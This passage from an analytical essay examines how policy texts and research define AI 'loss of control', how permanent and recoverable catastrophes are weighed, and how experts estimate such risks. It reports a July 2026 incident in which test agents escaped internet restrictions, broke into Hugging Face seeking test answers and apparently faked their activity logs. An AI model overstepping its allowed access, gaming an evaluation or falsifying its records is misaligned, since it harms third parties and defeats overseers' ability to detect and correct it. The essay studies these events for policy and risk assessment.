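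They also object that "point" suggests a precision that the science lacks. One review put the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation anywhere from 1.4 to 8.0°C of warming. In some climate models, the circulation collapses in one run but not in another with identical emissions, so no single level of warming can be the threshold. The problem is worse in societies, where a change that looks sudden may have causes going back decades, and people can judge only in retrospect whether it was irreversible.

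They also complain that the frame conveys urgency without helping anyone to act. Governments tend to change policy after a visible crisis such as a flood, and a tipping point is hard to recognise even as it happens. If scientists announce a threshold and nothing dramatic follows, people may believe the next warning less. Others may decide it is too late and give up. These claims are partly hypotheses. In one experiment, people who read about tipping points and people who read about steady climate change had similar beliefs about whether anyone could control it. That is evidence against both the idea that the frame spurs people to act and the fear that it makes them give up.

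Defenders accept much of this. In Helmholtz Klima's *Tipping points*, the climate scientist Gerrit Lohmann prefers to speak of "critical ranges", because random variations can make a system tip sooner or later. But he thinks the concept is still useful because it shows how abruptly the climate can change, and that people who wait for the change lose the chance to adapt gradually. This is a good argument for acting early, even without knowing the threshold, but it doesn't support using a tipping point to date a loss of control.

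Kopp and colleagues propose a useful test for any such claim, which is to ask what each government or company would do if, and only if, it knew that a tipping point was near. For a hospital whose staff are losing their skills, the answer could be weekly practice without AI. Nobody can answer the question for a claim that "society" will tip until someone specifies what is changing and who could change it back.

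## Sorting catastrophes: official definitions and published scales

Officials have to classify AI incidents now, without a measured tipping point, so they rely on written definitions of loss of control. These definitions differ on whether the loss has to be hard or impossible to reverse. The same event can therefore count as loss of control in one official text but not in another.

### How official texts treat reversal

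The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted by Barrett and colleagues. This definition doesn't mention whether the loss can be reversed, so a ten-minute loss fits it as well as a permanent one. Some researchers would defend including temporary losses. Barrett and colleagues cite the view that losing control of an AI system is a psychological harm in itself, which people should prevent whatever its other consequences.

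The first International AI Safety Report, from 2025, defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead required that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Five months later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* kept the older wording, although the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the Singapore Consensus steering committee.

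The older wording depends on what people know. Suppose an AI system escapes on Monday, and on Friday engineers discover a cheap way to delete it. Under the older wording, control was lost for those four days because there was no clear path to regaining it. Under the 2026 wording, control was never lost, because a cheap way to regain it existed all along. The 2026 wording also counts it as a loss of control when the path is clear but ruinously expensive, a case the older wording left open.

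That answer puts recoverable and permanent losses in the same category. Gruetzemacher thinks the new definition suits emergency planning because it leaves out incidents that threaten no catastrophe, but someone estimating existential risk has to separate the two and count only the cases in which regaining control is impossible. Even those may not all be existential. Gruetzemacher notes that a permanent loss of control need not lead to extinction or catastrophe, though it would probably lock in a worse future than people could otherwise have had.

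*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law also requires developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office. Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that three of the four require actual harm, including loss of control, which counts only if somebody dies or is hurt. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. None of the four depends on whether people can undo the harm.

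### Three events under four texts

The first event in this table is based on a real one, and the other two are invented.

| Event | EU Code, read literally | Singapore Consensus | 2026 safety report | Must the developer tell California? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a company's database against instructions, and its user stops it at once | Yes | No | No | No |
| An AI system spreads through a country's banks. Nobody is hurt, and engineers know how to remove it, but replacing the computers will cost $200 billion | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, because of the damage |
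| Governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they can't take them back, though they can still shut down any single model | No | Yes | Unclear | No |

Only the third event is permanent, but the EU Code's definition does not cover it because that definition is about control of a model. The Singapore Consensus explicitly includes it, since it covers AI systems gradually gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence. Under the 2026 safety report, the event counts if systems that people can switch off one at a time are "outside of anyone's control" as a group.

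*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes the real case behind the first event. Stix and colleagues don't think the EU meant to count it as loss of control. The Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and one company's deleted database does not. Their reading is more sensible, because otherwise every purchase an AI agent makes without permission would be a loss of control, and the term would be useless for deciding which incidents are emergencies.

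### Apollo Research's scale

Stix and colleagues proposed three categories to separate small failures from large ones. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps requiring great sacrifices. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and their main example is human extinction.

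They derived the categories from 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They looked for passages that described in detail how AI could lead to some outcome, and kept those that fitted at least one of four official definitions, which left 40 scenarios of loss of control. Three of the definitions came from the EU Code and the 2025 versions of the safety report and the Singapore Consensus. The fourth, from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is broad enough to include a system acting beyond the scope its operators intended.

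Only 12 of the 40 scenarios were concrete enough for Stix and colleagues to estimate the cost of the outcome. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The other eight are two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure, a war, a cyberattack, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

Stix and colleagues wanted to place each scenario by its severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). They used economic loss to stand for both. A disaster that harms more people usually costs more, and so does one that takes longer to stop, as studies of power cuts and heatwaves have found. A loss of *D* dollars gets the score

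*score = 100 × log₁₀(D) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)*

The scale is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. A loss of $550 trillion, the figure for extinction, scores 100. The border between a deviation and a bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, which scores 62. Stix and colleagues based this border on a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security and others, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. They found no published dollar figure for an existential catastrophe, so they describe the upper border as illustrative.

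The lowest cost among the 12 scenarios is $30 billion, and that scenario scores 71. None of the 12 is a mere deviation, which supports their view that researchers use "loss of control" for events much larger than today's AI failures. The absence of deviations also serves one of their aims, to stop people "crying wolf" over minor malfunctions.

Stix and colleagues' other main finding, that researchers mostly discuss bounded loss of control, is weaker. It rests on eight of the 12 scenarios being bounded, but those eight are only a fifth of the original 40. Stix and colleagues excluded 28 scenarios because they couldn't meaningfully estimate their cost. They acknowledge that this filter may also favour extinction, whose cost is unusually easy to calculate.

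### Why the scale can't show permanence

The graph plots the 12 scenarios by severity and persistence, but each scenario has the same score on both, so they all lie on one diagonal line. Stix and colleagues note this in a footnote. They argue that severity and persistence are nearly equivalent for these scenarios, and that the literature rarely gives enough detail to score persistence separately.

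Two invented cases show how a recoverable loss and a permanent one can occupy the same point on the graph. In the first, AI systems escalate a war that costs $100 trillion, and the world has fully recovered 50 years later. This case scores 95 for severity and 95 for persistence. In the second, an AI takeover leaves people $5 trillion a year poorer for ever. An economist who discounts future losses at 5 per cent a year would also value this loss at $100 trillion, so it gets the same scores.

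The logarithmic scale makes this worse near the top. A loss of $275 trillion, half the figure for extinction, scores 98. On the graph it would look almost the same as extinction, even though the survivors might rebuild everything.

Stix and colleagues left permanent disempowerment off the scale because its effects are too uncertain to express in dollars. But some versions would cause no economic loss, such as AI systems ruling forever over people who grew richer every year. The scale gives 0 points to a loss of one dollar, so it has no score for a loss of zero.

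Even a separate measure of persistence wouldn't solve the problem, because they use the word to mean how hard it is to stop the harm, not how hard it is to repair. They compare it to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones up again. Suppose an AI system poisons a continent's farmland in one day, and engineers switch it off the next morning. Persistence is low because the harm stops spreading within a day, but the soil may be useless for centuries. Conversely, if nobody can remove an AI system from the telephone network for 50 years, but it only drops a few calls, persistence is high even though nothing serious needs repair.

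Their description of strict loss of control uses the other meaning, since it covers harm from which no later action could let society recover. The category is therefore about repair, while the axis is about stopping. An assessor who uses the scale should keep the cost as a measure of severity, report recoverability, R(t), beside it, and state the criterion for recovery. The war might then score 95 with a 90 per cent chance of recovery, and the takeover 95 with no chance of recovery.

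### The July 2026 incident

We can try these definitions on a real event, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed first-hand account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software, and had tried to keep them off the internet during the test. They got online anyway, shared what they found with one another, and looked for the test's answers on other companies' computers. Most of them already had the right answers but believed these weren't enough to pass, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

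The agents first got unauthorised internet access on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who dealt with a resulting outage in early July didn't understand its significance. They rebuilt the affected system by 8 July, and the agents were back online the same day. Over the next few days, the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Not all of them took part, and some refused because they considered it clearly wrong.

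Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. At OpenAI, a security alert on 19 July set off an investigation, and staff began to stop the test runs. The next day they connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July, and later said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it.

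This was a loss of control under the EU Code's literal wording, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its own agents for weeks. It was not one under the Singapore Consensus's wording, because once staff understood the problem, they had a clear path to regaining control by stopping the runs. The 2026 safety report's definition also excludes it, unless the cost of stopping the runs was extreme.

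On Apollo's scale, the incident is a deviation if it cost less than $1.4 billion. The harm to Hugging Face was probably far below that, but OpenAI also reported "significant cost and delays" to its research, and in late August a large training run was still on hold. An assessor who counted that delay and valued it at $2 billion would score the incident at 63, making it a bounded loss of control. The cost of precautions should be reported separately, because otherwise a more cautious response would make the same break-in look worse.

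None of these labels captures the slow response, which is the most worrying part. OpenAI began to stop the runs 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. Persistence, as Stix and colleagues define it, measures how hard it is to stop the harm once somebody tries, but the chance of recovery also depends on how soon they try. In the earlier example of escaped AI copies that multiply by 10 per cent a day, a response after 54 days would have been far too late for the company and its government, and a group of governments would have had one day left to act.

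OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the alerts go off, this would make a real difference to whether losses are recoverable.

### Why California did not require a report

OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. A state official told California lawmakers on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the law's category for deceptive models could have applied.

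Soon after the disclosure, Arnold and Llerena thought the question was unclear. The deception has to be aimed at the developer, happen outside a test designed to bring it out, and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They thought the last condition was the hardest to meet, because the incident hurt nobody and did limited financial damage. They also noted that public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Mission Local reported that an investigation by METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That strengthens the case for deception but doesn't settle whether the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

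Their main objection is that the law requires a company to report what a model did only after the company has decided that the model was deceptive and dangerous, even though the purpose of a report is to help others make that judgment. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way.

The reports would also contain too little information for officials to apply a definition based on reversal, because existing laws require little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena suggest that officials should also learn how much time and effort it took to stop the harm or regain control. Without that information, an official can't tell whether an incident ended easily or almost continued.

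A law triggered only by deaths can't give a warning in time if the first deaths come after the point of no return. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill of his would have covered the July incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required companies to keep a "kill switch", which bears directly on whether people can recover, but SB 53 left out that requirement.

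The rules are changing. OpenAI, which had opposed the earlier bill, has asked for a stronger SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In September Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed bill (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

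### Catastrophic and permanent harm in company reports

California's threshold also affects what companies publish about their models. SB 53 requires large developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but sets no standard for how they do it, according to a legislative analysis for the California State Assembly. A catastrophe under the law can cost as little as $1 billion, which scores 61 on Apollo's scale. Extinction, at $550 trillion, is 550,000 times as large. A company can discuss everything between the two under one heading without saying which outcomes would be permanent. It could also leave out a permanent loss of human power that killed nobody and damaged nothing, because the law doesn't count that as a catastrophic risk.

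Some companies consider control as well as damage. Stix and colleagues note that Google DeepMind has committed to assessing whether its models could "undermine human control". But a model's ability to undermine control doesn't show whether people could regain it, which also depends on what they have prepared. In its account of the July incident, OpenAI warns that future models could allow "real loss of control", but doesn't say whether such a loss would be reversible.

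The omission can hide large differences in the risk of a permanent catastrophe. Suppose two companies each report a 1 per cent yearly chance that their models cause a catastrophe, but one in a hundred of these catastrophes would be permanent at the first company and half would be at the second. The yearly chance of a permanent catastrophe is then 0.01 per cent at the first company and 0.5 per cent at the second, 50 times as high. Each company could show the difference by adding one sentence to its report: "Of the catastrophes we considered, we estimate that [share] would be permanent, meaning that [what people would never regain]."

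## Weighing permanent against recoverable losses

A company that reports its risks needs to say how much of the risk is of permanent loss, because writers on existential risk give a permanent loss far more weight than a recoverable one, even if both kill the same number of people at first. How much more weight a permanent loss deserves depends mainly on how long humanity would otherwise last and how good its future would be.

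### What only a permanent loss takes away

Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of people with a war that kills everyone. The second war would kill only 80 million more people, but Parfit thought it many times worse because it would also prevent all future lives. Survivors of the first war could rebuild over several centuries, and humanity might then last for billions of years.

Bostrom turned this reasoning into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, for people who want to do as much good as possible, whoever benefits. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Under this rule, preventing a recoverable catastrophe matters only if it makes a permanent one less likely.

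Ord adds a practical reason to treat permanent losses differently. People usually learn to manage a danger by trial and error, but Ord told the interviewer Fitch that after an existential catastrophe "we won't have a next time".

A permanent loss can be much worse in expectation than a recoverable one that is ten times as likely. If value is measured in centuries of human life at today's level, the expected loss from a catastrophe is its probability multiplied by the number of centuries it would take away. A 20 per cent chance of losing one century, after which people recover fully, is an expected loss of 0.2 centuries. If the future would otherwise last 1,000 centuries, a 2 per cent chance of losing all of it is an expected loss of 20 centuries, which is 100 times as bad.

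If the future lasts only ten centuries, the permanent risk also has an expected loss of 0.2 centuries, so the two risks are equally bad. If the future is shorter, the recoverable risk is worse. Ord points out that humanity has about a million years left if it lasts as long as a typical species. With 10,000 centuries left, the permanent risk would be 1,000 times as bad as the recoverable one.

### Small differences in the odds of recovery

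Most catastrophes could turn out either way, so an assessor has to multiply again:

*existential risk = chance of catastrophe × (1 − chance of recovery)*

If a catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance of happening and people would have a 99 per cent chance of recovering from it, it adds 0.2 percentage points of existential risk. If their chance of recovering is 90 per cent, it adds two points. Someone might call recovery "very likely" in both cases, yet the second risk is ten times the first. Research on recovery from collapse is too rough for us to distinguish 99 per cent from 90, even before we account for an AI system that opposes the recovery.

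If a catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance of happening and people have a 90 per cent chance of recovering from it, raising the chance of recovery to 99 per cent reduces existential risk as much as cutting the chance of the catastrophe to 2 per cent. Stored seeds, printed manuals and power stations that work without AI could therefore be worth as much as a very successful prevention programme. If the future would otherwise last 1,000 centuries, the one case in ten that people don't recover from accounts for 99 per cent of the expected loss.

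People who recover may also face the same danger again. Suppose that a civilisation has a 20 per cent chance of collapsing each time it builds advanced AI, that it recovers from 90 per cent of collapses, and that it builds advanced AI again after each recovery. The chance that it eventually collapses permanently is 2.4 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if we count only the first collapse. The difference is small because a second collapse is unlikely. If the chance of collapse were 80 per cent each time, the chance of permanent collapse would be 29 per cent instead of 8.

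### Judging a loss before or after the fact

These calculations assume that an assessor can tell which losses are existential. Greaves surveys the possible definitions. One of the main choices is whether to judge an event by the loss it turns out to cause or by the loss it could be expected to cause when it happened.

Judged after the fact, an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves suggests that a large fraction might mean 90 per cent, though 50 per cent would also be reasonable. An AI takeover that destroyed 70 per cent of the value would be existential under the 50 per cent threshold but not under the 90 per cent one.

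Under a definition of this kind, nobody living under an AI-backed dictatorship could be certain that it was an existential catastrophe, because it might still fall. The definition can also include harmless acts. Suppose someone helps a stranger across a road, which slightly changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, and a century later one of those people sets up a permanent dictatorship. Helping the stranger would then count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not obviously a problem, because nobody could have known which way to act.

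Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead judge an event before its outcome is known. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by probability. If a free future is worth 100 and a dictatorship is worth nothing, a takeover that leaves a 1 per cent chance of escape cuts the expected value from 100 to 1. The takeover is therefore an existential catastrophe from its first day, even if people later escape.

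Bostrom's and Ord's definitions refer to lost potential, but "potential" could mean several things, and whether an event counts as a loss depends on which is meant. If humanity's potential is the best future that remains possible, a takeover with a 1 per cent chance of escape leaves it intact. Greaves adds that even extinction might leave it intact, because physics allows a freak fluctuation of particles to reassemble humanity.

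| Event | Value actually lost | Best future still possible | Expected value at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of falling lasts for ever | Existential | Not existential | Existential |
| The same dictatorship falls after 20 years | Not existential | Not existential | Existential |
| Someone helps a stranger, which unforeseeably leads to a permanent dictatorship | Existential | Not existential | Not existential |

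Expected value gives the most useful answers for anyone deciding what to prevent, because nobody can know in advance whether a takeover will last.

Potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity follows its best possible course of action. This definition is close to recoverability, R(t). Greaves rejects it because many scenarios are worrying because people won't follow the best course. For example, a dictatorship would end tomorrow if the dictator did the right thing. An assessor can partly answer this objection by specifying whose best course is meant, since the best plan available to the dictator's subjects may have almost no chance of success. But Greaves's objection holds for estimates of total risk, which should be based on what people will probably do.

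An assessor who uses expected value also has to distinguish events that cause losses from news that reveals them. Suppose people living under the secretly permanent dictatorship in Greaves's earlier example discover that it is permanent. Greaves shows that this discovery counts as an existential catastrophe if the assessor asks how much people would lower their expectations on learning of it, but not if the assessor asks what it would cause. Greaves prefers the causal question, which is also the safer one for AI. A test showing that an AI system has been out of control for months may justify a higher estimate of risk, but the result should not be counted as a further loss.

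### Assigning a risk to a period and counting it once

Estimates of existential risk usually cover a set period, such as the next hundred years, but a catastrophe's effects may come centuries after its causes. Ord assigns delayed disasters such as climate change to the century in which their point of no return falls. In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, he calls that point "the time when humanity's potential is destroyed".

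Cotton-Barratt and Ord reason the same way about a hypothetical regime that nobody can escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Dating the catastrophe to the extinction would put the blame on the volcano, but people had already lost nearly everything when the regime took power.

Mixing the two ways of dating can count a risk twice or leave it out. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that emissions before 2100 make a collapse after 2100 unavoidable, and a 3 per cent chance that AI systems take over shortly before 2100 and the last chance to remove them passes shortly afterwards. Dated by the point of no return, the risk is 1 per cent this century and 3 per cent next century. Dated by the disaster, it is 3 per cent this century and 1 per cent next century. If one assessor counts emissions and the AI takeover for this century, and another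 counts the climate collapse and the lost chance to remove the AI systems for the next, each reports about 4 per cent. Adding their figures gives about 8 per cent, twice the true total.

A gradual loss can be divided among several periods. Suppose a takeover reduces the chance of a free future from 100 to 90 per cent, and the chance then falls to 50 per cent over the next decade and to zero in the decade after that. An assessor who uses a threshold has to assign the whole loss to a single date, while one who uses expected value can assign 10 percentage points to the takeover, 40 to the first decade and 50 to the second. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that a takeover that leaves a slight chance of escape, followed by the loss of that chance, is two existential catastrophes. That works as a description of events, but counting catastrophes would suggest that humanity had lost two futures. Adding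 up the percentage points avoids this because the total can't exceed 100.

Double counting also arises when one disaster makes another more likely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a great war, and that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is 4 per cent without the war and 8 per cent with it, perhaps because countries at war skip safety tests. The overall risk from AI is then 4.4 per cent. Preventing the war would reduce it to 4 per cent, so the war is responsible for 0.4 points. An assessor who lists AI at 4.4 and war at 0.4 and adds them gets 4.8 per cent, which counts the 0.4 points twice.

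Ord treats war as a risk factor, which raises the total risk without being a separate item in it. In the interview with Fitch, Ord guessed that perhaps a tenth of this century's existential risk would disappear if people could rule out war between great powers. Ord puts the total at one in six, so that tenth is about 1.7 percentage points, which the risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons already include. Ord also thinks climate change matters more as a risk factor than as a direct threat.

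Unclear categories can cause the same mistake. Ord gives "unaligned artificial intelligence" about a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and nuclear war about one in 1,000. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) points out that it is unclear whether the AI figure includes misuse by a power-hungry group, or AI tools that upset the balance between nuclear powers. If such a tool led to a nuclear war, a reader couldn't tell whether the war belonged in the AI estimate, the nuclear estimate, both or neither.

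As with recoverability, an updated risk estimate should separate changes in the danger from new information about it. Ord (2024), in *The Precipice revisited*, reports that countries are lowering the risk from climate change by controlling emissions better, and that a better understanding of the climate has made extreme warming look less likely.

### Discounting and continuing risk

Permanent losses matter more than recoverable ones because they extend into the distant future, so the difference shrinks for anyone who gives distant centuries less weight. Economists do this with a discount rate. At 1 per cent a year, a benefit in 100 years counts for a little over a third of the same benefit today. The table applies three rates to the earlier comparison between a 2 per cent chance of losing everything and a 20 per cent chance of losing the next century. It assumes that the future has no fixed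 end and that every year is equally good.

| Discount rate per year | Value of the whole future | Permanent risk compared with recoverable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 century | About a sixth as bad |
| 0.1% | 10 centuries | About equally bad |
| 0.01% | 100 centuries | About 10 times as bad |

Whether a discount rate is reasonable depends on what it is for. A rate of 1 per cent a year that expressed only a preference for people alive today would make one life now worth 145 lives in 500 years. Ord and many other philosophers reject such a preference because they think people don't matter less for being born later.

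A better reason to discount the future is that it may never arrive. The economist Nicholas Stern used a rate of 0.1 per cent a year to allow for the chance of extinction. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high. Stern's rate makes the future worth 10 centuries, and a rate ten times lower makes it worth 100. Someone who finds both rates equally credible should average these values. The average is 55 centuries, which corresponds to a rate of about 0.02 per cent, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

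Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, develops the point about extinction into the most important objection to the weight of permanence. Many people who call existential risk overwhelmingly important also think it is high. But if it stays high, humanity probably doesn't have a long future to lose. In a model that Thorstad takes from Ord, every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction, so the expected value of the future is

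*v × (1 − r) ÷ r*

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent a century, but nearly 1,000 if it is 0.1 per cent. People who get through the present century can expect 1 ÷ *r* centuries, counting the present one. The earlier comparison with 1,000 centuries therefore assumes that the risk from everything else is only 0.1 per cent a century. If that risk is 10 per cent, the expectation falls to ten centuries and the two catastrophes are equally bad. If it is 20 per cent, the recoverable one is twice as bad.

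In the model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whatever the risk was to begin with. Cutting it from 20 to 10 per cent saves ten percentage points of a future worth five centuries, and cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent saves one point of a future worth 50. Thorstad finds that the value of reducing risk stays small under several changes to the model. If each century is better than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk is still worth only half a century. Without that growth, removing a tenth of that risk from every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

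Permanence regains its weight if the danger is temporary. Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", which a civilisation passes through after it invents the means to destroy itself and before it learns to control them. Ord likewise believes that humanity will never face a more dangerous period than this one. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century at first and then drops to 0.1 per cent. The future is then worth about 640 centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, but only about 15 if it lasts 20. The risk therefore has to fall soon and stay extremely low for permanence to carry much weight.

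Thorstad doesn't think the evidence supports this hypothesis well. One possible reason to believe it is that safe and very capable AI systems might protect people from most other dangers. But an assessor who relies on this reason has to explain why such systems would remain safe for hundreds of centuries.

A better reply is that nobody knows what the future risk will be. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* reports that Beckstead assumes a chance of at least 1 per cent. That 1 per cent alone adds 100,000 centuries to humanity's expected future. An assessor who was 99 per cent sure of Thorstad's gloomiest figure should therefore still treat a permanent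 loss as vastly worse than a recoverable one.

The arithmetic in this reply is correct, but the result depends on the least reliable number in the calculation, the chance that the future lasts a billion years. If that chance were one in a million, the average would fall from 100,000 centuries to about ten, plus whatever the likelier futures were worth. There may also be no correct average. Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that the evidence supports a spread of possible values so extreme that ordinary methods can't give the future an expected value, and proposes a new method that can. Until people agree on a method, an assessor should state the assumed length of the future next to any claim that one risk is 100 times as bad as another.

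### Futures between success and catastrophe

Maxipok divides futures into those with an existential catastrophe and those without, and treats all futures in each group alike. William MacAskill argued in the essay series *Better Futures* (2025) that people should also try to improve the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill and Assadi argue directly against Maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026).

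In one thought experiment, terrorists could use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make every later century 5 per cent worse. If a future in which humanity survives without this government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. The government adds one point by preventing extinction but takes away five by making the future worse. It is still the better choice under Maxipok, which counts only the reduction in extinction risk.

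The rule would be safe if nearly all likely futures were either close to the best possible or close to worthless. Bostrom himself said the concept of existential risk is most useful to the extent that futures fall into these two groups. One argument for this split is that any reasonably good civilisation would keep improving until it was close to ideal. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

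Another argument is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than any ordinary use, so a future that misses it is almost worthless by comparison. They are undecided about that claim, but argue that it wouldn't be enough to make every future either a success or a catastrophe. Different groups could settle different star systems and use them differently. If groups that use their resources in the best way control 40 per cent of all resources, the future gets roughly 40 per cent of its possible value, which is neither a success nor a catastrophe.

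Their objection matters for AI because a takeover or a gradual loss of influence could have a partial result. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that people permanently lose enough influence to make their future 30 per cent worse. Over 1,000 centuries, the expected loss is six centuries, 30 times that from the 20 per cent chance of losing one century. Yet an estimate of existential risk would leave out this loss, because humanity keeps most of its potential. Convergence Analysis calls such a loss a "non-existential trajectory change".

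This objection to sorting outcomes into two groups still depends on permanence, since the lost 30 per cent matters only because it lasts. MacAskill and Assadi think that some values, institutions or divisions of power are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct, because AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely and copy themselves exactly. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* stresses that this does not reduce the absolute value of preventing existential catastrophes. In Maxipok's defence, Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb, but an assessor can improve on it by reporting permanent losses by size, for example those that destroy 10 to 50 per cent of the future's value and those that destroy more.

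### Harm that people would recover from

The remaining objection is that focusing on the distant future makes terrible but temporary suffering look unimportant. The book chapter *Existential Change* argues that the best-known definitions measure the loss of long-term value and ignore the effect on humanity at any particular time. It adds that this value is either the definition's author's own vision of a high-tech future among the stars or a vague idea of "our potential".

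Greaves describes a case that tests how much permanence should count. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in unrelieved torture. They outnumber everyone who could be expected to live after 2200, but they leave no descendants, and by 2200 life is back to normal. By expected value alone, this could be as bad as extinction, but a definition that also requires permanence excludes it. Greaves allows such a requirement because real dangers don't look like this case, and the requirement keeps attention on the dangers that matter. This is a practical reason, and it doesn't imply that suffering matters less because it ends.

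People also disagree about how bad extinction would be. Someone who thinks an act is bad only if it is bad for somebody may not count it as a loss that future people never exist. Someone who cares much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness may not think extinction is bad at all. Greaves expects that many of these people would still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. Separate estimates of extinction and permanent disempowerment are therefore useful to more readers than a combined one.

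Counting indirect effects removes part of the conflict, because a recoverable catastrophe can lead to a permanent one, as the calculations for recovery and war showed. Preventing the recoverable one therefore often reduces both kinds of loss. The conflict remains when people must accept a recoverable harm to avoid a permanent one. Cremer and Kemp (2021) warn in *Democratising Risk* that the field has not dealt with the dangers of exceptional measures against catastrophe, and that its current methods might increase harm.

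The argument from permanence could justify an emergency shutdown of power and communications that does great harm to avert a small risk. Suppose the shutdown would certainly destroy a tenth of a century's value, through deaths and lost output, and that people would then recover. If the future would last 1,000 centuries, the shutdown is worth ordering when it removes a risk of permanent loss greater than one in 10,000. If the future would last ten centuries, the risk must exceed one in 100. During an incident, nobody could reliably tell a risk of one in 10,000 from one in a million. Before accepting harm on that scale, a government should ask for a separate estimate of the expected deaths from the shutdown and check whether the order would still be justified if the future were short.

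## Asking experts for the probability of an unrecoverable outcome

Comparing a permanent loss with a recoverable one requires a probability for each, and most published figures for AI come from asking experts. Their answers depend heavily on which catastrophes the question counts. In May and June 2026, the median AI expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, the median expert gave 5 per cent by 2050 if AI advances rapidly up to 2030, and 1 per cent if it advances slowly.

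### What the newest surveys count

By 2100, the chance of the larger catastrophe rises to 10 per cent with rapid progress and 2 per cent with slow progress. Neither figure is a probability of existential catastrophe, because the question covers deaths but not whether the loss would be permanent.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The study defined a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Any one of these was enough, so a large enough financial crash would count even if nobody died. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of such an outcome within five years, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).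 The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

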